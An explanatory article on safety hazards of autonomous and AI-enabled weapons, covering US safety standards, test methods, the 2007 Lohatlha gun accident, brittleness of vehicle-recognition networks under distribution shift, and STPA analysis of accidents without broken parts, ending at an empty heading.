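# Safety hazards of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons and how test programmes find them

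## How weapons are tested for safety and what AI changes

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. AI-enabled weapons use an AI model for at least one function, such as identifying vehicles in a camera image. A weapon can be either or both. Both kinds can kill people nobody meant to attack, including their own crews. Before a weapon is fielded, safety engineers try to find the ways this could happen. Much of their evidence comes from test and evaluation, in which testers record how a system behaves and judge the results against stated criteria. This section starts with US terms because the United States has published much of its practice.

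### Hazard, mishap and risk

The core text is the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. For example, a worn safety catch on a rifle is a hazard, and a shot that goes off when a soldier drops the rifle is a mishap. The risk depends on how badly such a shot could hurt someone and how often it is likely to happen.

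Engineers grade severity in four steps. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. At the other end, a negligible one costs less than $100,000 and no lost working day. Probability runs from frequent down to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, and there is a separate level for hazards that the designers have removed altogether. Each pair of grades has a fixed risk level:

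| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

For weapons, the first column matters most because it covers hazards that could kill. Such a hazard stays at medium risk or above, however rare the mishap, until designers remove it. Warnings and training do not count as removal. Designers must consider remedies in a set order: removing the hazard, changing the design to reduce it, adding a device that interrupts the accident, adding a warning, and finally relying on procedures and training. A weapon can still enter service with known hazards if an official with the necessary authority formally accepts the remaining risk. If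 that risk is serious or high, the users' representative must also agree.

This scheme needs a probability, which is usually unavailable for software. A new targeting program has no failure record like a gearbox's, and the records of other programs are a poor guide to it. By 2012 the Department of Defense was telling engineers not to rely on severity and probability alone for software, and to look also at how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. The top category on its five-step scale, "Autonomous", covers software that controls such hardware with no chance for a person or another mechanism to step in safely before a mishap. If such software could cause a death, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. A programme that skips this work must record the software as a high risk, and its manager then decides whether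 to pay for the analysis or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version of the standard from September 2023 as current. But by 2024 a joint working group had a charter to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one, according to conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association.

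### The stages of testing

During design and engineering, developmental testing looks for faults and checks the product against its specification, often one component at a time or in simulation. Operational testing comes later and has typical users operate the weapon under realistic conditions, to find out whether it works for them and is fit for use. Live-fire testing assesses survivability (whether the system withstands attack) and lethality (whether its weapon has the intended effect on a target).

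Two recent documents adapt these stages to AI. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, better known as DoD Manual 5000.101, took effect in December 2024 and sets procedures for the operational and live-fire stages. For example, testers must withhold a set of test data from the developers, and live-fire tests must include attacks on the system's data and model as well as its armour. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. As issued, it leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This is a large gap for a weapon that learned its steering or tactics by trial and error in a simulator.

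The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage. This non-binding guide lists difficulties and methods that may help with each. It recommends against treating the stages as a sequence in which each team finishes before the next begins, because developers now change software too often for that.

### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

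In the guidebook, the Department of Defense treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, and AI as one way to do that task.

A naval mine explodes when a ship's hull, noise or magnetic field sets it off. No operator picks the ship, so the mine is functionally autonomous, although its trigger is simple and uses no AI. A homing missile steers itself towards a target that a person chose, which makes it semi-autonomous under DoDD 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Its seeker may or may not use machine learning. A contractor might train a target recogniser on thousands of labelled images to draw boxes on an operator's screen. This recogniser uses AI but is not autonomous, because it only advises the operator. A drone that uses the same recogniser to choose and strike targets by itself is both autonomous and AI-enabled.

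The guidebook does not cover aids that advise humans and do not physically act, so only the manual applies to the recogniser on the screen. Under MIL-STD-882E, the same trained model moves up the scale of control when an engineer transfers it from the display to the drone, even though its parameters have not changed. Testing the model by itself therefore cannot establish how dangerous it is.

### Why the concern is greater

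The case for extra concern about a weapon like the drone has four premises, and the two US documents supply them between them:

1. Part of the weapon's decision logic comes out of training data, and nobody wrote it.
2. No operator stands between a wrong decision and its effect.
3. Designers and testers must therefore prevent, in advance, the errors that an operator would have caught.
4. To do this they must show that hazards are absent, which is much harder than showing that one is present.

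**Thus:** the same amount of testing supports less confidence in such a weapon than in a conventional one.

The Department of Defense explains in its manual that programmers write conventional decision logic by hand, while an AI-enabled system derives its logic from patterns in training data. Its behaviour can depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate, and two training runs on the same data can produce different models. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains why this makes testing harder. Testers can sample only some of the conditions a weapon will meet, and they need some understanding of its mechanism to infer how it will behave in the others. Someone who has tested a hydraulic pump at −20 and +40 degrees can reasonably predict how it will perform at +10, but testers have no basis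 for that kind of inference when the system is a black box.

Some systems are opaque to testers for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary claims had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes. Better contracts could fix this part of the problem.

Autonomy can remove the human operator to different degrees. A human may approve each action, watch and step in when something looks wrong, or be absent, and a single system can operate in all three ways during one mission. The Department of Defense describes the operator as an independent layer of protection, with years of training in avoiding risk. But operators also cause accidents. By the Department's own account, accidents with its systems kill several people and cost millions of dollars every year, even with highly trained crews. Removing the operator prevents some errors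 but also removes a check on others, and which effect is larger will probably differ from weapon to weapon. The weapon certainly loses an independent check, because a gunner and a sensor seldom make the same mistake at the same moment for the same reason.

If the second premise holds, the third more or less follows. Responsibility moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Engineers have to make decisions in advance that a gunner would have made after seeing the scene. Testing also becomes riskier, since it often has to begin before anyone fully understands the hazards.

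Premise 4 is the weakest on its own, because it is true of every weapon. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a weapon has fewer than one mishap in a million firings, testers would need about three million independent firings without a mishap. Nobody does that even for an ordinary gun. MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to look for hazards systematically and an official to accept the remaining risk; it does not require proof that no hazard exists. But an official can accept only a risk that somebody has found. Engineers can draw on physics and the failure records of similar parts when they assess hardware, but they have much less of either for a learned component, so premise 4 is persuasive mainly because of premise 1.

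The argument applies fully only to the drone. It applies less to a mine, which has no learned logic, and to the on-screen recogniser, as long as a person keeps checking its output.

The Department of Defense reports in the guidebook that respondents to surveys at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems identified safety as the most critical challenge for these systems. The surveys are useful evidence of where practitioners expect trouble, but they record opinions and don't measure accident rates.

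The hazards themselves fall into five groups:

- **Failure in untested conditions:** the system meets something unlike its training or test data and gets it wrong.
- **Unsafe interaction without a broken part:** every component does what its specification requires, and together they still cause harm.
- **Failed human supervision:** the person who should step in lacks the time, the information or the doubt to do so.
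- **Hostile manipulation:** an adversary corrupts the system's data or feeds it inputs that make it err.
- **Change after approval:** an update, further learning or new surroundings make the old test results unreliable.

### The objection that none of this is new

The mishaps look familiar, whatever causes them. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives five examples, all of which have happened with crewed weapons: abnormal operation, inadvertent firing, firing on unintended targets, damage from the system's own weapon, and collision. Mines and homing weapons are old, complex software has been running weapons for decades, and MIL-STD-882E has had an "Autonomous" category since at least 2012.

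In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense states that the fundamental techniques of system safety "remain unchanged" for unmanned systems. Porter and colleagues similarly say that testers still identify the tasks a system has to do, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points that let them infer performance across the conditions.

They reply that AI changes how well the standard techniques work at each step. The techniques seem to lose the most effectiveness at the last step, for the reason the pump example gives. The 2021 guide gives a different example, in which safety analysts list the states a system can be in and judge whether each is safe given what the system is doing at the time. Having weapons armed is safe when the system is engaging a target but unsafe while it is in transit to a depot. The analysts then check the transitions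 between states. A machine that keeps learning in service may create states, and even whole modes of operation, that the analysts did not list. The Department of Defense recommends that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it, and that the operator should be able to switch learning off. This second example mostly does not apply if the developers freeze the model before it enters service.

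The "Autonomous" category partly supports the objection, since it shows that engineers in 2012 had allowed for software that nobody could stop in time. The category fits AI-enabled weapons well enough, but the prescribed analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code fits them much less well. An analyst can read every line of code around a trained neural network and still not know why the network mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, because its behaviour depends on a mass of numerical weights.

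Believing that AI brings nothing new can also lead programmes to skip the tests it needs. Porter and colleagues recount that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None reported that they did, although the Center's own count was several hundred. Budgets or politics may explain part of the discrepancy, but managers who don't think their programme uses AI are unlikely to order tests meant for AI.

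### The South African gun accident of 2007

It can be hard to tell whether an accident belongs to this subject. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at South Africa's Combat Training Centre at Lohatlha, a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of line and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Within days ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the military was looking into a possible software glitch, and the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) still described the weapon as a computerised gun that had malfunctioned.

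The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a fuller account, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Eight guns stood 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal drill. The repaired gun then swung completely to the left and fired. All eight guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims at the target and clamps the barrels in place. In the guns' other mode, electric, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew sets in advance.

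A board of inquiry blamed a broken mechanical link on gun 124, according to the minister's announcement, reported by Semono (2008) in *Lekota*. The link connected the selector lever for the hand-motor actuator to the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun sideways. A technical committee of independent engineers and scientists learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had never told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The board called for a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again.

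Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and the police had both ruled out software and human negligence, but also quoted Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, who was sure there had been negligence. According to Young, the gun's end-stops were missing. These should keep the gun from turning outside its permitted arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. The minister told parliament that the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht reported eight shells in two seconds. Those rates differ at least thirtyfold, so one of them must be badly wrong. A broken traverse link explains the swing better than it explains the firing. The full report might clear this up, but the government withheld it, and according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the opposition was still asking for it under a later minister.

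According to the official account, this was not an autonomy failure. The gun selected no target, and the mode in which a computer limits the barrels was not in use. Nothing in the findings points to learned software. Sheared pins in other guns strongly support this conclusion, though it remains slightly uncertain because the report was withheld. Under MIL-STD-882E, this was a conventional hazard of catastrophic severity, which would have been a serious risk even at a "remote" probability, but no one in South Africa knew to assess it.

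The case is still relevant to the argument about AI, for two reasons. First, the minister said that each of the eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds without a mishap the day before the accident. Those rounds, at least 4,000 in total, did not reveal the problem with the pins. Second, inspectors could open up the rest of the fleet after the accident and look for the same defect. If the cause had been a trained model, all 48 guns could have carried identical copies of it, and an inspector would have found nothing broken in any of them.

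## Failures in conditions that were never tested

The average test score can be the same for a system with ordinary inaccuracy, whose errors are scattered, and a brittle one, which fails under particular conditions. Suppose a target recogniser identifies the right vehicle in 99 per cent of its test images. If its errors are random, a commander can plan for about one misidentified vehicle in a hundred in any weather. But a recogniser that is always right in clear air and always wrong in fog gets the same score if one test image in a hundred is foggy, and it will misidentify every vehicle in a foggy week.

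Brittleness usually shows up under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds, described here with x as the input and y as its correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. This typically happens when a model trained on daytime pictures is used on a night flight. In a label shift, p(y) changes, as when the enemy deploys large numbers of a vehicle that was rare in training, though each one looks as expected. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same image has a different correct label. This happens when one army captures the other's tanks and uses them, and a better camera does not help because the tanks look the same.

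### How far recognition scores fall

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how a change of scenery affects a network that identifies vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR can map the ground from an aircraft at night or through cloud. The images show 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya trained the network on 19,584 images from two plain settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on 77,791 images from a factory, a city and a wood. The network identified the correct type in 96.8 per cent of held-back images from the training settings and 22.8 per cent of images from the new settings. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

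To find out why, Shaya repeated the training with part of every image blanked out. With only the background left, the network still scored 75.6 per cent in the training settings, but 6.9 per cent in the new ones. With only the vehicle left, its score in the new settings rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. So the network had partly learned to recognise the ground, which misled it in unfamiliar places. This accounts for only eight of the 74 points lost. Some of the rest may come from the vehicles' own radar signatures. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which describes how a drone collected the images, reports that buildings and trees can hide a vehicle or weaken its echo.

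This was a harsh test because the training images showed only 11 of the 40 vehicle types on bare soil and the other 29 only on sandstone. A programme with more varied data should lose less accuracy. The vehicles were also civilian, but the same shortcut exists in MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network scored 99.1 per cent on whole MSTAR images and still scored 73.3 per cent with the vehicle blanked out.

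Shaya ran a further experiment that bears more directly on unintended engagements. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and of ten other types from only one, then tested at the angle those ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network identified 9.0 per cent of the ten types' images correctly and mislabelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle. It scored 68.6 per cent on those 30 types, so a user would have had little warning. In a weapon, the same error could label a bus as a missile launcher. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. The viewing angle is always known, so the system can refer an image to an analyst when the nearest training angle is too far away. A drone with no operator could not do this and would have to hold fire.

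Camouflage produces a similar fall in ordinary photographs. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector at TNO, a Dutch research institute, on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and measures how accurately the detector names each vehicle and draws a box around it. The detector scored 86.6 on 190 pictures of seven types without camouflage, and 56.8 on 303 pictures of the same seven types under branches, netting or special camouflage material. The camouflaged set is small and uneven, so the 30-point drop is a rough estimate, but it is much larger than the two or three points by which repeated training runs varied.

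Sometimes nobody can predict which condition will matter. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on images of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third. They attributed the difference to video quality.

A model can become more accurate without becoming less brittle. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting a general-purpose image model to 18 types of military vehicle by training only its final layer. The training raised accuracy on clean images from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. The researchers also measured average accuracy under simulated snow, ranging from no cover to total cover. This average was 54 per cent of the clean accuracy before the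 training and 36 per cent after it. These figures imply that average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30 to 32 per cent. Testing on clean images alone would not have revealed how little the training helped in snow.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers can rule out with 95 per cent confidence any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The upper bound on p therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

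| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The trials in the last row would take more than eight years at ten live firings a day. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

In its guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with prior knowledge. How much this can shorten the programme depends on how good the prior knowledge is. Testers who begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely get almost the same 3/n upper bound on the failure rate. A newly trained network has no failure record to justify a more favourable starting point.

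The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Weapon tests tend to break both assumptions. A camera that films a tank for ten seconds can produce 300 frames, but if the recogniser gets one frame wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. Similarly, Shaya refused to divide images at random between training and testing because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. Suppose 30,000 frames come from 300 passes of 100 frames each, and outcomes within a pass have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 600 independent trials. The testers can then rule out only failure rates above 1 in 200, instead of those above 1 in 10,000.

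Representative conditions are harder to get, because test ranges have their own terrain and crews prefer to fly in good weather. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that most of the flights that produced the radar images above took place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and no rain. An enemy also influences where and when the fighting happens, and may learn from the weapon's responses which conditions it handles worst.

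Even a balanced programme supports weaker claims about each condition than about the whole. If 1 per cent of 30,000 trials without a failure took place in snow, testers have 300 snow trials and can rule out only failure rates in snow above 1 in 100. That weaker limit is the relevant one when the weapon is used in a winter campaign in snow. The same problem arises with older technology. The 4,000 safe rounds at Lohatlha would put the mishap rate below about 1 in 1,300 if each round were an independent trial. Rounds fired from eight guns on one day are far from independent, and they were weak evidence about a gun that technicians had just repaired.

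### The arithmetic of coverage

Testers could go through the conditions systematically instead of sampling them. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors in its guidebook: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. With four levels of each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take 287 years to test at ten live trials a day. Terrain, background clutter and enemy action add more combinations, and the Department estimates that the total could easily reach billions or trillions.

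Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of a few factors at a time. In pairwise testing, each level of each factor must appear at least once with each level of every other factor. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720. A single test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these combinations. At least 16 tests are needed, and a few dozen are enough if they are carefully selected.

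The saving depends on the assumption that one factor or a pair of factors is enough to trigger a failure. If glare causes a failure whenever the ground is wet, some test will include glare on wet ground. If the failure also needs a low viewing angle, the tests may well miss it, because any three factors have 64 combinations of levels and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them. Testers can cover every triple instead, but that takes at least 64 tests, and covering combinations of more factors takes even more.

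Pairwise testing also assumes that a fault causes a failure every time its trigger is present. This is reasonable for a programming error, but a recogniser that is right 70 per cent of the time in glare on wet ground can easily pass if only one test combines the two. The method also assumes that the levels chosen for each factor represent the values between them. Shaya's results suggest that this assumption can fail badly. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. A tester who used those 15-degree steps as the levels of a factor would know little about the angles in between. Pairwise testing also cannot cover a factor that the testers did not list.

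### Four datasets, one of them withheld

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) divides the data for an AI model into four sets:

| Dataset | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers fit the model to it |
| Validation | Same population as the training data | Developers check learning and adjust settings |
| Test | May be the same population again | Developers and testers both assess the finished model on it |
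| Independent test | No item in common with the other three | Testers alone judge operational performance on it |

Testers withhold the independent set because a dataset loses value as evidence each time a developer makes a choice based on it. Suppose a contractor builds 20 versions of a recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and keeps the one that scores best on 300 shared test images. If the versions make their errors independently, the winner will score about 93 per cent by luck. The developers may sincerely believe the improvement is real, but the winner will score only about 90 per cent on images that played no part in the choice.

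Keeping test images hidden from developers does not by itself solve the problem of distribution shift. Shaya's network scored 96.8 per cent on new images because they came from the same places as its training images. The Department of Defense therefore also requires the independent set to contain examples from outside the training distribution, represent operational conditions and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. Testers can draw on existing defence planning scenarios for this. The Department suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely their combinations of features match those in the expected theatre. It also expects the set to grow over time. Adding new data also helps because developers gain some information about the hidden images each time they learn a score and respond to it.

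Testers can find these failures only if they can obtain or construct unfamiliar examples. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that large, representative samples are hard to get, especially for combat against a foreign adversary.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a rare failure. If 1 mission in 10,000 goes wrong, 100 random missions have about a 1 per cent chance of including a failure. Several methods are meant to find such failures in fewer missions.

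In differential testing, engineers give the same inputs to two or more similar programs and investigate wherever the outputs disagree. Nobody has to label the images first, so a team can run a million of them through two recognisers and have analysts look only at those where the results differ. However, both programs may make the same error, which the comparison would miss. Shaya repeated the radar experiments with a second network, which its developers had trained in advance on about 180,000 radar images instead of photographs. It relied on the background even more heavily than the original network did, and it scored 16.8 per cent in the new settings. Because both networks relied on the background, agreement between them would be poor evidence that either was right.

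Fuzz testing feeds software random or malformed inputs. The Department of Defense guidebook treats it as part of a wider search for failure paths, which also includes lost network connections, exhausted memory and events that arrive in the wrong order. Testers check whether the system reports the error, recovers, or at least degrades safely. This works well on the conventional code around a model, where a crash is easy to recognise, but it is less informative about the model itself. An image classifier given random noise usually returns a vehicle name without raising an error, and a test script cannot flag a wrong answer unless testers have supplied the right one.

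Automatic domain randomisation began as a way to train models in simulators. Testers choose which settings may vary and set a range for each. The settings cover the surroundings, such as lighting, weather and terrain, and the machine, such as sensor noise and motor limits. An algorithm then repeatedly draws a value for each setting, builds the scene, runs the mission and records the outcome. This produces many odd combinations that a person writing scenarios by hand would not think of. But a failure that needs thicker smoke than the chosen range allows will never occur in these tests. If the developers trained the model with the same randomiser, the test conditions resemble the training conditions, so the results are closer to a validation score than to an independent test.

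Boundary search uses each result to choose the next test. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for this purpose. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, explain that military ranges can run only a very limited number of live tests on increasingly complex vehicles. Their tool uses optimisation to explore the possible scenarios beforehand. Naval test facilities have used it on unmanned underwater vehicles, to find the surroundings that trigger faults in their safety behaviour. In outline, the search goes like this:

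1. Testers decide what can change in a scenario, such as the positions of obstacles or the strength of the current, and how to score the vehicle's behaviour.
2. A computer simulates an initial spread of missions.
3. The software fits a surrogate model to the results, a quick statistical approximation that predicts the score for settings nobody has run.
4. It looks for places where a small change in the settings should cause a large change in behaviour, simulates missions there and updates the surrogate.
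5. After many rounds, testers take scenarios from either side of the boundaries to the range.

For example, a vehicle might pass safely to the left of an obstacle that starts 50 metres ahead, but hesitate and hit one that starts 48 metres ahead. Testing at 200 metres would waste a live trial, because everyone already expects the vehicle to avoid the obstacle at that distance.

There is some evidence that directed search works. In overtaking tests of autonomous racing software, it found several times as many crashes as random sampling did. Because directed search concentrates on conditions likely to cause failure, it finds failures far more often than they would occur in use. Testers therefore cannot treat its results as a failure rate, or apply the 3/n rule when it finds no failures. The surrogate can also miss a small, isolated set of failure conditions if none of the early missions falls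 near it. A programme needs directed searches to find hazards and representative trials to estimate how often they would occur in use.

### Simulation and its blind spots

Running this many tests is only possible with simulation. The Department of Defense distinguishes three kinds of test component. Live components are real systems in real surroundings, virtual components are simulated systems operated by real people, and constructive components are simulated systems operated by simulated people. Testers can combine them. For example, a real drone can fly over an empty range while a computer feeds simulated enemy vehicles into its sensors, which lets testers observe its navigation in real flight without its targeting endangering anyone.

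The Department of Defense advises programmes to begin with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live parts as the system matures. Constructive tests can be run in large numbers. Thirty thousand ten-minute missions take 208 days on one computer running at normal speed, and about two days on a hundred computers. Some autonomous software is built to work only in real time, so speeding up the simulation makes it less realistic.

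Simulation also allows cleaner comparisons than a range does, because no range can repeat a flight exactly with only the weather changed. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports tests of drone detectors on pairs of synthetic scenes that differed only in weather. Snow lowered mean average precision by 8.2 to 12.2 points, depending on how precisely the detector had to place its box around the drone. The extra errors seem to have been missed drones, not false alarms.

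Simulators are limited by what their builders already know. If the builders did not think of sun glinting off wet netting, 30,000 simulated runs without a failure bound the failure rate only for conditions without that glint. Simulated effects can also be crude. Experiments on radar images commonly imitate an obstructed vehicle by setting part of the image to zero, and *ATRNet-STAR* notes that real obstructions look different.

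Stein and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind when they tried to repair their detector by using an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training pictures. When the edits included artificial branches and netting, the detector's overall score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, compared with 62.6 when plain black bars were added instead. But the editor made poor imitations of multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military material, probably because its training data contained few pictures of it. On that material the detector's score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, a drop about as large as the variation between training runs. The team could correct the problem only after noticing that the imitations were poor. They then adjusted the editor using 14 real pictures of the material, and the score rose to 76.5, or 79.8 with a larger share of synthetic images.

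The standard answer to doubts about a simulator is to check it against live trials, using the simulator's own results to choose the conditions for those trials. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a cycle for doing this. Testers run large batches of cheap simulations and discard the conditions in which the system plainly succeeds or plainly fails. They then run expensive, realistic tests where the outcome would tell them most, and compare the average and spread of the results with those from the simulations. A mismatch usually means that the simulation contains a wrong assumption, which the testers correct before they repeat the cycle. The Department also recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer. This makes the weapon and its test less likely to share the same mistakes.

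Using simulator results to choose live trials works well when the simulator includes a factor but models it wrongly. If snow is too transparent in the simulator, for example, a live trial in snow should expose the error. The method works less well when the simulator omits a factor altogether, because its results will never lead testers to that factor. Testers should therefore choose some live trials in other ways, such as at random or from the suggestions of soldiers who know the terrain.

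The number of live trials also limits what the comparison can prove. Suppose 59 representative live trials all match the simulator's predictions. By the same arithmetic as before, the two could still disagree in up to 5 per cent of cases. That is 500 times the 1-in-10,000 failure rate that the simulated missions were meant to rule out. Engineers therefore need some other reason to trust the simulator, but they have no well-tested theory of how a neural network responds to an unfamiliar scene.

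## Accidents in which no part is broken

The tests in the previous section are designed to find components that give wrong answers, such as a recogniser that fails in fog. People can also be harmed when every component meets its specification. These accidents result from an unsafe control action, which is a command that a person or machine gives when it shouldn't, fails to give when it should, gives at the wrong time, or holds for too long or too short a time.

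A US Navy pilot ferrying missiles carried out a planned test that called for aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed the plan, and the software and the missile had both worked as designed.

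Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe a similar accident with a spacecraft. Sensors on its landing legs were sensitive enough to produce false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software should not have been running yet, but engineers had started it early to even out the processor's load.

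Inspectors would have found no broken part to replace after the missile launch, whereas after the gun accident at Lohatlha they could check the other guns for sheared pins.

### Why the usual methods tend to miss them

In a fault tree, an analyst starts from an accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a bomb might drop by accident if the release switch short-circuits and a safety lock also fails. If these failures are independent and have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, the accident has a probability of 1 in 10 million per flight. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst works in the other direction, listing the parts, asking how each one could fail and tracing the consequences.

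An analyst could write "software fires the wrong missile" into either one, but going through a list of parts and asking how each could break is unlikely to prompt the idea. The analyst would also have no sensible failure rate to enter, because the software will do the same thing whenever an antenna is in the way. Multiplying probabilities can mislead as well, because it assumes that failures are independent, and two computers built to the same mistaken requirement will make the same mistake together.

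Reliability and safety are therefore separate properties. The Navy's software was dangerous even though it worked reliably, and an unreliable missile that never launches may be quite safe.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem, in which people and software must keep the system out of hazardous states. The analysis starts from commands instead of parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects.

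Suppose a drone carries a missile that homes in on a laser spot. Once the operator gives permission to attack a vehicle, the weapon software tracks the vehicle and fires when it is in range. Separate flight software steers the drone. While the drone is tracking the vehicle, a bus pulls up beside the vehicle, and the operator orders the drone to return to base.

Step 1 is to define the losses and hazards. The losses here include the death of a civilian and the destruction of the drone. One hazard is that the drone can fire after the operator has decided against the attack. The corresponding safety constraint is that the drone must not fire once the operator has called off the attack.

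In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands each person or component sends and the information that comes back. The operator is at the top, the two programs are below, and the aircraft and missile are at the bottom. The operator sends the return order to the flight software and permission to fire to the weapon software. The operator's screen shows the drone's position and the word "Returning", but not whether permission to fire is still in force. The diagram has no line from the return order to the weapon software, which should already worry the analysts.

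Step 3 is to take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and the return order can be an example of each:

| Type | Example with the return order |
|---|---|
| Not given | The bus arrives and the operator leaves the drone to continue its attack |
| Given | The operator orders a return while the weapon software still has permission to fire |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The order arrives just after launch, so the drone turns away and the missile loses its laser spot |
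| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A radio fault cancels the order halfway home, and the drone goes back to its attack |

In step 4, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give the unsafe command and how it would lead to harm. Many of these involve the process model, the picture of the situation on which a person or program bases its commands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. Here, the operator assumes that "return" ends the attack, and the screen seems to confirm it. The weapon software still has a valid permission and a target in range, so it fires during the turn. Its specification required it to hold a target through turns, because drones turn often, and both programs would pass their own tests.

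The designers could make the return order cancel the permission and show the weapon's status on the screen. They would also need a rule for a missile already in flight, since turning back immediately could send the missile astray.

A person and a program can also come into conflict when both act sensibly. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that aborts a landing when its fuel is too low for another attempt. The software infers a strong crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude and follows its rule to abort immediately. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, so they expect the aircraft to land and see no reason to force a landing.

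### An aircraft flown by a neural network

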